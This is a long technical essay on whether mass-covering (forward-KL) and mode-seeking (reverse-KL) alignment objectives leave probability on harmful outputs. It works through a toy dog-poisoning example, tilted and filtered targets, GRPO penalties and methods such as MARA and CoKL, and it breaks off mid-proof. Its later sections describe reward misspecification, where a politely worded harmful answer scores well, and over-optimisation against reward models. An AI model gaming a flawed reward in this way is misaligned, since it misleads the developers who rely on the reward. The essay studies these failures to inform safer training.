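# Does mass-covering alignment leave probability on harmful outputs?

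## The two training objectives and what counts as leftover harm

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and sampling from them. After its first training on web pages and books, it assigns some probability to useful answers and some to offensive, dangerous or false ones. Developers then train it further to shift probability toward the useful answers, a stage called alignment or post-training. Many alignment methods rely on a reward, a number that scores an answer. The reward comes either from a second model trained to predict human preferences or from an automatic check, such as comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution.

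Training can use a reward in two ways. In imitation, developers collect sampled answers, score them, and train the model to reproduce them, giving better answers more weight. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new answers, and a policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of each one according to its score, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both methods minimise a measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but in opposite directions, which textbooks call mass-covering and mode-seeking. These labels describe how a model spreads its probability, which affects both how varied its answers stay and how much probability remains on harmful ones.

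### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night. A real model can produce a huge number of replies, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Answer A suggests talking to the neighbour, answer B suggests a noise complaint to the council, and answer C explains how to poison the dog. Before alignment, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

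The policy, written π, is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model, written π₀, is the model that training starts from and that drift is measured against. The harmful mass, h, is the total probability that a policy gives to harmful answers to a prompt. For the reference model, h is 0.1.

The support of a distribution is the set of answers with probability above zero. A language model computes its probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so in principle its support includes every possible string, including recipes for poison. The practical question is therefore how small h becomes.

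Harmful mass alone is a poor measure of how good a policy is. A model that always replies with A has h = 0, but it no longer gives B, which is better advice for someone whose neighbour won't listen. When answers can be checked, researchers often measure this kind of loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At large k, pass@k reflects coverage because one rare success is enough.

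### The two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same answers, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q changes the result. Let p be the target, the distribution that training aims at. The forward KL is then KL(p‖π) and the reverse KL is KL(π‖p).

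Take a target that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and compare two policies that both miss it.

| | A | B | C (harmful) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Wide policy | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Forward and reverse KL rank the two policies in opposite order. For the narrow policy, the terms of the forward sum are −0.273 for A, 1.109 for B and 0.055 for C, so nearly all the divergence comes from the missing noise complaint (B). For the wide policy, the terms of the reverse sum are −0.171, −0.082 and 0.759, so the divergence comes from the excess of poison (C). A procedure that could only choose between these two policies would pick the wide one under forward KL, with 35% harmful mass, and the narrow one under reverse KL, with almost no B.

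*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, explains the contrast by how each sum behaves as the policy's probability for an answer goes to zero. If the target's probability for that answer stays positive, its term in the forward sum grows without limit, while an answer the policy never gives adds nothing to the reverse sum. Forward KL is therefore mass-covering, meaning that it heavily penalises giving too little probability to anything the target contains. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, which means that it heavily penalises giving probability to what the target nearly excludes and only lightly penalises dropping part of the target. The paper slightly overstates this when it describes collapse onto one mode as free of penalty. In the example, a policy that moves all the probability from B and C to A has a reverse KL of 0.45.

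The forward penalty is infinite only when the policy gives zero probability to an answer that the target gives positive probability. Each forward term is weighted by the target's probability, so lowering a rare answer's probability to a small positive value adds little to the penalty. For example, a policy with probabilities 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 has only a quarter of the target's harmful mass, but its forward KL is just 0.026. Mass-covering training therefore rules out removing C altogether but only weakly penalizes making it much rarer.

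*TMPO* strengthens the covering claim with Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the forward KL is below δ, every answer's probability is within √(δ/2) of the target's. But the inequality holds for either direction of KL, so a small reverse KL to the same target gives the same guarantee. The guarantee is also loose for rare harm, because a divergence of 0.02 allows an answer's probability to be off by up to ten percentage points.

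### The target that a reward defines

Where does a target with 4% harmful mass come from? Give A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. The standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback is to maximise

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

the average reward of the policy's answers minus a penalty for distance from the reference model. The coefficient β is the KL strength. When it is small, the reward dominates.

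Now define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is one:

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

This is the tilted target. Solving the definition for the reward gives r(y) = β · log( p(y)/π₀(y) ) + β · log Z. Putting that into J makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p).

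The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted target. A policy that can take any shape scores best when it equals that target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made this argument for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about which text to produce, the reward as evidence, and the tilted target as the updated belief. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the identity in the exact form above and adds the conditions that Z and the relevant averages must be positive and finite.

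With β = 1, the weights in the dog example are 2.718 for A and B and 1 for C. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, the target used earlier. The harmful probability in the target drops to 1.5% at β = 0.5 and to about five in a million at β = 0.1. It never reaches zero, because exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward. The tilted target therefore keeps the whole support of the reference model, and a perfect optimiser of either objective would reproduce the remaining harm.

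Some requirements are all-or-nothing, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The natural aim is then the filtered target, which is the reference model with every unacceptable answer removed and the rest rescaled. For the dog prompt, the filtered target is two thirds A, one third B and no C. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how this distribution relates to the tilted one when rewards are only 0 or 1. As β shrinks, the tilted target approaches the filtered one. Leakage is any probability that a policy still puts on answers the filtered target excludes.

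### Two losses for one target

A reverse-KL fit takes its samples from the policy. The model generates an answer, the reward function scores it, and the algorithm subtracts that answer's penalty, β · log( π(y)/π₀(y) ). The policy gradient then changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to the result, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the average score. An answer whose penalized score is below the baseline becomes less likely.

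For a forward-KL fit to the same target, the samples should come from the target, which nobody can sample directly. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, show how to get round this with a method called VAR (Variational Alignment with Re-weighting). They begin by expanding the divergence:

KL(p‖π) = −H(p) − E_p[ log π(y) ].

The entropy H(p) is a constant, so the task reduces to maximising the average log-probability that the policy gives to answers drawn from p. They then rewrite this as an average over answers drawn from the reference model, correcting each one by the ratio p(y)/π₀(y). By the definition of the tilted target that ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, and the quantity to maximise becomes

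E_π₀[ ( exp( r(y)/β ) / Z ) · log π(y) ].

This is ordinary supervised training in which each example carries a weight. Of a thousand answers sampled for the dog prompt, about 600 would be A, 300 B and 100 C. The weights are 1.07 for A and B and 0.39 for C, which makes the weighted shares 64%, 32% and 4%. C, the poisoning advice, is still a positive example, but with a reduced weight. No answer gets a negative weight. Du and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a negative weight would let the loss fall without limit as the model pushed that answer's probability towards zero.

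In practice, VAR departs somewhat from its derivation. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so VAR estimates it from the other answers in the training batch, assuming these are spread evenly across the space of all answers. This assumption is hard to believe for a batch of ordinary size.

The choice of KL direction is thus separate from the choice of target. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024), which covers reinforcement learning outside language, presents forward and reverse KL as two options for fitting the same reward-tilted policy, and suggests that very expressive models may reduce the difference between them. If the policy can match the target exactly, both fits have the same optimum. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) stress that the two fits differ under misspecification, when no setting of the model's parameters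 reproduces the target.

### Where common methods fall

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest alignment method, uses no reward. It trains a model on demonstrations, usually written by people or by a stronger model. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, derive the method's loss as a forward-KL fit to the distribution of the demonstrations, so harmful material in the data becomes part of the target. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead samples demonstrations from the reference model, discards those that fail a check, and trains on the rest.

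PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation) are the best-known policy gradient algorithms for language models. GRPO scores each answer relative to a group of other answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Training answers come from | What it aims at | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | Distribution of the demonstrations | Forward |
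| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Reference model, after a filter | Filtered target | Forward |
| Reward-weighted regression with exponential weights | Reference model, with weights | Tilted target | Forward |
| VAR | Reference model, with weights and an estimate of Z | Tilted target | Forward |
| PPO with a KL penalty | The policy | Tilted target | Reverse |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | The policy | Tilted target in intention | Reverse in intention |
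| Policy gradient without a penalty | The policy | Highest-reward answers | No KL fit |

The GRPO row is hedged because the value of GRPO's penalty and the gradient used in training correspond to opposite directions of KL. The penalty for a sampled answer is π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1, and its average over the policy's own samples equals the reverse KL to the reference model, KL(π‖π₀). But GRPO differentiates this expression while treating the samples as fixed. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that the result is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), up to an irrelevant constant. (They call this direction "reverse"; the names vary across papers.) In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) reach a matching expression token by token and conclude that GRPO's version does not optimise the intended objective. Of the four common implementations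 they examine, only adding the plain log-ratio to the reward, as PPO traditionally does, gives an unbiased gradient when the policy trains on its own fresh samples.

GRPO as usually written therefore comes close to reward maximisation with a forward-KL penalty, which differs from a forward-KL fit. The fit minimises KL(p‖π) and covers the target, in which C has 4%. The penalty adds β · KL(π₀‖π) to a reward objective and covers the reference model, in which C has 10%. The optimum is also different. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives one proportional to π₀/(λ − r), where λ is a normalising constant, instead of the exponential tilt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares forward and reverse penalties in mathematical training of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and finds that the reverse penalty works better. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is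 that the forward penalty keeps the model's answers more random than is useful for mathematics.

Without a KL penalty, the tilted target no longer applies. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or on several if they tie, even when exploration is perfect and the reward captures exactly what people want. They see this as a defect in the objective, but grant that in tasks such as translation there is a case for caring only about the best output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected reward itself and says the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

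The case in this row of the table occurs in practice. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that recent recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty for diverging from the reference model. He also warns that reinforcement learning is equivalent to a reverse-KL fit only when that penalty is used.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimisation) is missing from the table because researchers disagree about where it belongs. It trains on pairs of answers and raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Ji and colleagues classify it as a forward-KL fit to the tilted target. Their theorem covers a generalised DPO that compares many answers at once and weights them by a reward model, in the limit of infinitely many samples. Ordinary DPO, with two answers and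 one human label, is a special case of that loss but is far from the limit. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead groups DPO with reinforcement learning, as a method that uses the mode-seeking reverse KL. Much of this disagreement comes from not distinguishing the penalty that defines the target from the loss used to fit it. DPO takes its target from an objective with a reverse-KL penalty, then approaches that target through a different loss. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes DPO in a third way, as similar to maximum-likelihood estimation on preferences. On this description DPO has no explicit regulariser, so it can give probability to answers the reference model would never select.

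### Four places where harm can remain

Suppose that after training the model still explains how to poison the dog once in every twenty-five replies. We cannot tell the cause from this rate alone. The target itself may contain that much harm, as the tilted target does at β = 1. The target may be free of harm, but the policy may be misspecified and unable to match it. The training samples may have been too few to include the harmful answer, so the data contained no direct information about it. Or the reward may have been wrong, for instance because a politely worded version of C scored as well as A.

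Korbak and colleagues make the central distinction here, between defining the desired distribution and approximating it, and argue that either step can fail separately. They also note that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want. The choice of KL direction is part of the approximation. A mistaken reward changes the tilted target, so fits in both directions approximate the same wrong distribution.

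Common accounts of the two objectives give little space to these distinctions. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) opens by describing supervised fine-tuning as mode-covering and reinforcement learning as mode-seeking, and treats this as settled background for a different topic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that these labels can mislead if one naively expects the mode-covering method to preserve a model's older skills and the mode-seeking method to abandon them.

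Applied to safety, the same reasoning implies that a forward-KL fit keeps both diversity and harm, because it must cover everything in the target. A reverse-KL fit loses both, because it can concentrate on a few high-reward answers and drop the rest. On the dog prompt, a model trained by imitation would still suggest talking to the neighbour, contacting the council and, occasionally, poisoning the dog. A model trained by reinforcement learning would end up recommending only a talk with the neighbour.

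## Theory: the harm left when training reaches its optimum

This prediction fails in the simplest case, where the model can represent its target exactly and is trained to the optimum. Fitting the same tilted target with forward KL or reverse KL then gives the same distribution, with the same probability on harmful outputs and the same mix of acceptable answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). When they fitted a Gaussian, which has only a mean and a width to adjust, to a more complicated target, the two directions behaved as textbooks describe. They then fitted a table of freely adjustable probabilities, and both directions reproduced the target. They consider large pretrained models to be more like the table. Dymetman, in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, disagrees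 and treats a model that cannot match its target as the normal case in practice. If GX-Chen and colleagues are right, the direction of the fit adds no harm, and any remaining harm depends on the target.

### How much harm the tilted target keeps

Suppose the reward is 1 for every harmless answer and 0 for every harmful one. For a given prompt, let A0 be the reference model's harmful mass and A1 = 1 − A0 its harmless mass. Tilting multiplies the harmless mass by exp(1/β) and leaves the harmful mass as it was. After rescaling, the harmful mass is

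h = A0 / ( A0 + A1 · exp(1/β) ).

On the dog prompt, A0 is 0.1, and the formula gives the same figures as before, from 3.9% at β = 1 down to 0.0005% at β = 0.1. These percentages, and any others in this section without a cited source, come from the formulas, not from measurements of a trained model.

Suppose an attacker writes a prompt that makes the reference model give a harmful answer 99 times out of 100. At β = 0.1, the tilted target still gives one about once in 220 replies, compared with once in 200,000 on the dog prompt. Tilting divides the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), on every prompt, so a prompt with higher odds before tilting has proportionally higher odds afterward.

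Dymetman argues that β is for this reason a poor way to specify what a developer wants. Solving the formula for β gives

1/β = log( (1 − h)/h ) + log( A0/A1 ).

To make 90% of answers acceptable, β must be 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's answers are acceptable and 0.45 if 50% are. If 90% already are, no tilt is needed. Dymetman prefers to choose the share of acceptable answers first and then calculate β from an estimate of A1. For a harm rate of one in a million, β must be 0.086 for the dog prompt and 0.054 for the attacker's prompt. A single β for a whole training run has to be small enough for the worst prompt.

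The values of β used in practice are often smaller than that. Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default in a popular training library, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. With a correct reward that separates harmless from harmful answers by one point, the tilted target at β = 0.04 contains about one harmful answer in 700 million, even on the attacker's prompt. (If the gap is g points, g/β replaces 1/β in the formula.) So if a model trained toward this target at such a setting still gives harmful answers at a noticeable rate, the tiny probability calculated here is unlikely to be the reason. A smaller reward gap, a wrong reward or a failure to reach the target would be more plausible.

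### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

A forward-KL penalty changes the target itself. The objective is now

E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) + β · Σ π₀(y) · log π(y) + constant.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must have the same value for every answer. Call that value Λ. Then

r(y) + β · π₀(y)/π(y) = Λ, which gives π(y) = β · π₀(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ).

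Λ has to exceed the highest reward, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one fixes it. With a reward of 0 or 1, that requirement is a quadratic equation with the solution

Λ = ( 1 + β + √( (1 + β)² − 4 · β · A0 ) ) / 2, and h = β · A0 / Λ.

At β = 0.1, Λ is 1.091 on the dog prompt and 1.001 on the attacker's prompt, which leaves 0.92% and 9.9% of the probability on harmful outputs, respectively. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the share of correct answers. It also proves that, under either penalty, this share stays below one for any positive β unless the reference model is already perfect.

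| β | Dog prompt, tilted target | Dog prompt, forward-KL penalty | Attacker's prompt, tilted target | Attacker's prompt, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 5.1% | 97.3% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 93.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.92% | 0.45% | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.10% | practically 0 | 0.99% |

On the attacker's prompt, the forward-KL penalty leaves less harm until β drops to about 0.16, and more below that. Forward KL weights each answer by its probability under the reference model, so it only slightly penalizes making a rare answer common, and on this prompt the harmless answers are the rare ones. Once β is small, the result depends on the penalty for making the harmful answers rarer still, which is much larger under forward KL.

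Moving a small amount of probability from a harmful answer to a harmless one raises the average reward by that amount under either penalty. Per unit of probability moved, the reverse-KL penalty rises by β times the difference between the two answers' values of log(π/π₀). This increase grows only logarithmically as the harmful answer becomes rarer, and it equals the gain in reward when π/π₀ is exp(1/β) times smaller for the harmful answer than for the harmless one. The forward-KL penalty rises by β times the difference in π₀/π. For the harmful answer, that ratio doubles every time its probability halves, so the increase equals the gain much sooner, when the harmful answer has fallen to roughly β times its original probability. On the dog prompt, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the harm under the forward-KL penalty, to 0.48%, but divides it by about 22,000 in the tilted target.

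*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward-KL penalty with reward r has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with reward −β · log(Λ − r). On the dog prompt at β = 0.1, this changes the reward for harmless answers from 1 to 0.24 and the reward for harmful ones from 0 to −0.01. The forward-KL penalty therefore acts like a reverse-KL penalty with about a quarter of the original reward gap.

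GRPO has a penalty of this kind, but it also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Vojnovic and Yun solve the case of two possible answers. With groups of two samples and a reward that always ranks the answers correctly, the worse answer keeps the same probability as in the forward-KL formula above, which is never more than β. With very large groups, it keeps at most β²/(1 + β²). As the policy improves, nearly all its rewards become equal and their standard deviation shrinks, so dividing by it enlarges the remaining reward differences relative to the penalty. At β = 0.1, the large-group formula gives about 0.01% for A0 = 0.1 and 0.97% for A0 = 0.99. Each figure lies between the table's two values for that prompt. The figures are for a policy that further training would not change, and the analysis omits GRPO's clipping of large updates.

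### What the optimum does to diversity

A policy with little harm may still have lost most of its useful answers. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the optimum itself is diverse, leaving aside how well training approaches it. Under the standard penalty, the normalising constant cancels when one compares two answers:

log( p(y₁)/p(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If two answers get the same reward, the last term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. On the dog prompt, A remains twice as likely as B. The same holds under a forward-KL penalty, because equal rewards give equal values of Λ − r. A correct answer that the reference model almost never gives will therefore remain rare compared with a common correct answer that gets the same reward.

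When β is small, even a slight difference in reward makes the better-scoring answer nearly certain. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model but differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, the better-scoring answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the better-scoring answer is less likely under the reference model, there is a β at which the two become equally likely. In one of their simulations, with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the predicted crossover was at β = 0.132, and the more likely answer switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

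Neither penalty guarantees coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues found in simulations that each produced broad policies at some settings and concentrated ones at others. They also prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the gradient of a reward objective with a forward-KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. The usual argument that such a fit covers its target therefore does not apply to the penalty. In the conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they conclude that under common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers, both penalties tend to produce targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. Equal rewards alone do not cause this, because if the reference model spreads its probability evenly over good answers,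 equal rewards preserve that spread.

Their remedy, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), changes the reward. It sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks as its anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every answer y at or above it gets

r(z) + β · ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) ).

The added term cancels out the higher probability that the reference model gives the anchor, so all good answers become equally likely in the tilted target. On the dog prompt at β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1.07. A and B then each have a probability of about 50%. C's probability falls from 5.0 to 3.8 in a million, so the more diverse target is also marginally safer in this example.

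GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Without MARA, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still gave both numbers about equally often. The target explains only part of the collapse in the runs without MARA. Equal rewards should have preserved the original model's ratio between 1 and 2, so the training process must have caused the rest.

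The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts against a reward model, then scored its answers to new prompts with a different reward model. MARA scored 1.45 with the standard penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, another policy gradient method. Out of ten answers to a prompt, MARA gave an average of 4.14 distinct ones with the standard penalty and 4.62 with the forward-KL penalty, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the forward-KL version stands out. MARA showed no gain over GRPO on a measure based on the meaning of the answers.

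In the third test, a model that proposes drug molecules found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 without it, given the same number of reward evaluations, but the number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59 with MARA. Across the three tests, MARA improved coverage most clearly where there were only two good answers and the reward could detect both. None of the tests measured harmful output.

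### Aiming at the filtered target

As β goes to zero, the tilted target approaches the filtered target, and Dymetman calculates how far apart they are at any given β. Their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers, is exactly h. The forward KL from the filtered to the tilted target is −log(1 − h). Both go to zero as β does.

The reverse KL to the filtered target is infinite at every positive β, because its sum contains the term π(y) · log( π(y)/p(y) ) for each harmful answer y, and the filtered target's probability p(y) is zero. It is also infinite for any other policy with full support, which includes every ordinary language model. Training on this measure therefore can't distinguish a policy that gives harmful answers 90% of the time from one that gives them once in a billion replies. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can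 approach the filtered target only indirectly, through a series of tilted targets.

A forward-KL fit can aim at it directly. Write π₊ for the policy's distribution over harmless answers alone, rescaled to add up to one, and p₊ for the filtered target. An identity in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* then splits the loss in two:

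KL(p₊‖π) = KL(p₊‖π₊) − log(1 − h).

The first term measures how far the policy has distorted the mix of harmless answers, and the second measures leakage. Both are zero only when the policy equals the filtered target. At its optimum, a mass-covering method therefore keeps the reference model's full variety of harmless answers and puts no probability on harmful ones, which the target excludes. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning fits the policy to a target of this kind. However, small leaks barely raise the loss. A leak of 1% adds about 0.01, and a leak of one in 10,000 adds 0.0001.

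The same paper proposes a method, CoKL (Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization), that lets reinforcement learning reach this optimum too. CoKL maximises reward but applies the forward-KL penalty only to the mix of correct answers, KL(p₊‖π₊). Shifting probability from wrong answers to correct ones therefore incurs no penalty as long as the correct ones keep their proportions. The paper proves that the optimum is the filtered target at any positive β, so the penalty no longer leaves probability on wrong answers. In a simulation with a small network and several correct actions per problem, CoKL covered more of the correct actions than an entropy bonus or an ordinary KL penalty in either direction, when compared at settings that put about 96% of the probability on correct actions. The algebra of the proof is the same if "correct" means "harmless".

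Training may not find the optimum, even when the optimum is the right one. Dymetman reports that a tiny model collapsed onto a few answers when gradient training began from the base model at a small β, even though the model could represent the filtered target. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

### When the reward is wrong

So far, every harmful answer has received a low reward. Suppose instead that C, the advice on poisoning the dog, comes in two versions. A blunt version has probability 0.09 in the reference model and gets a reward of 0. A polite version, with a sentence of sympathy for the sleepless user, has probability 0.01 and gets a reward of 1, the same as A and B. As β shrinks, the blunt version's probability approaches zero, but the polite version keeps its ratio to A and B, so its probability approaches 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. A filter that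 accepts the polite version produces the same 1.1%, and no choice of β or KL direction removes it.

A graded reward can do much worse. If the polite version scores 1.1, it becomes the best answer according to the reward, and the formulas give these totals for harmful mass:

| β | Tilted target | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 15.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 91.0% |

As β falls from 1 to about 0.25, the harm in the tilted target drops from 4.7% to a minimum of about 1.8%, while the reward mostly suppresses the blunt version. Below that, the small error in favour of the polite version has the larger effect, and the harm rises. A developer who lowers β to remove the last obvious harm can therefore make a hidden kind dominant.

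Forward-KL and reverse-KL fits to the tilted target share an optimum, so they amplify this error equally. A policy gradient reinforces the polite poisoning advice each time the model samples it, while reweighted likelihood gives it the largest weight of any training example, about 22,000 times the weight of A at β = 0.01. A pass/fail filter limits the damage here because it can't rank the polite version above the good answers.

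MARA makes an error at the threshold more serious. If the polite version scores 1, it counts as a good answer alongside the other two, and MARA would raise it from about 1% to a third of all replies. The method makes rare answers common if they score high on the reward. This is useful when the answer is an unusual solution to a problem, but it can also spread an unusual way of causing harm.

The reference model gives some protection against such errors, because an answer with very low probability under it needs a large reward advantage to become common. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested removing this protection by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading out its probability. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r/β), regardless of how rare an answer was under the reference model. In the dog example with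 the polite version scored at 1, this optimum would give the polite poisoning advice the same probability as A.

Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise online posts and looked for over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score higher on the reward model while its summaries get worse. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every model trained with the entropy bonus over-optimised. At lower rates, the smallest model trained stably, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The middle-sized model over-optimised even at these rates and never beat its starting point, while the version with a KL penalty remained stable. Most of the evidence comes from single runs on one task, judged by another language model, and it concerns poor summaries, not dangerous answers. The results still agree with the formula, which implies that keeping a policy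 close to a sound reference model can protect it from a faulty reward, but keeping its answers varied does not.

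## Theory: the harm left when the model cannot match its target

The results so far assume a policy that can represent any probability distribution over outputs. A real language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses limited computation to get each token's probabilities, so it may be misspecified, meaning unable to match its target. Minimizing forward KL and minimizing reverse KL then give different approximations to the target, which can put very different amounts of probability on harmful outputs.

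### Why a filtered target may be out of reach

In principle, a token-by-token model can generate any distribution over texts, because the probability of a text is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. But Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* that this doesn't guarantee that those probabilities are easy to compute.

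A filter can make them much harder. Suppose that on the dog prompt answer A begins with "Talk", while B (the council complaint) and C (the poison) both begin with "Get". The reference model opens with "Get" 40% of the time, and a quarter of those replies go on to the poison. The filtered target opens with "Get" only a third of the time. To match it, a model has to make a harmless first word rarer because of what might follow. The general rule is

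p₊(next token | text so far) ∝ π₀(next token | text so far) · P(answer ends up acceptable | text so far, next token),

where p₊ is the filtered target. For "Get" the product is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and for "Talk" it is 0.6 × 1. The last factor is an average over every possible continuation. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, note that conditioning on a constraint as simple as a keyword at the end of a sentence is often intractable. Their own method estimates the factor with a second, much simpler model.

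Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, consider two shortcuts for a filter that forbids one word. A developer could fine-tune the model only on sampled texts that don't contain the word, but the model would still give the word a positive probability. The developer could instead block the word whenever it is about to appear, which removes it completely but doesn't adjust the text before it. If the word is "malaria", the filtered target makes sentences about the dangers of mosquitoes rarer, but the blocked model begins them as often as before and ends them without the word.

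Dymetman, in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites such word checks as simple filters that researchers suspect make the target impossible to match, though nobody has proved this for them. Kim and colleagues know of no way to match the target exactly in these cases and doubt that one exists. However, they say an exact solution is available if the reference model is an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few words, or if the filter concerns only how the text begins.

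Kim and colleagues do have a proof for a specially built filter, assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The reference model writes a logical formula followed by a guess at values that make it true, and the filter keeps the text if the guess works. Checking a guess is quick, but the filtered target contains only formulas that have a solution, so a model with the same support would give zero probability to every unsolvable formula. Running the model on a formula would then quickly reveal whether it has a solution, which contradicts the assumption. The proof adapts *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which showed under a somewhat stronger assumption that unlimited training data and computation would not remove the obstacle unless the model's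 size grew faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

Both proofs depend on probabilities that are exactly zero, which an ordinary language model never produces. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which a model cannot even approximate its target well. The target consists of texts that state a number and then its two prime factors. A program can generate them easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the number first and then factor it. If factoring is hard, the total variation distance between any such model and the target is at least 0.99 (the maximum is 1) once the texts are long enough.

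This difficulty arises because the model writes from left to right and has no private memory. Arnon and colleagues show that a model allowed to insert tokens anywhere can write the factors first and then put their product in front. Lin and colleagues find that their limits also don't apply to models with hidden variables. A model that reasons in hidden text before it answers could choose the primes there, so these results apply less directly to it. None of the constructions resembles a safety filter. They show that a filter can be easy to check but impossible to build into a left-to-right model, but they don't estimate the gap for a filter that screens out dangerous advice.

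### Splitting the forward loss

When a forward-KL fit cannot reach the filtered target, its loss can come from leakage or from a distorted mix of acceptable answers. The identity from the previous section that separates the two has a short proof. Each acceptable answer has probability π(y) = (1 − h) · π₊(y), where π₊ is again the policy's rescaled mix of acceptable answers, and therefore

log( p₊(y)/π(y) ) = log( p₊(y)/π₊(y) ) − log(1 − h).

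The filtered target gives probability only to acceptable answers, so averaging over it uses this equation and nothing else:

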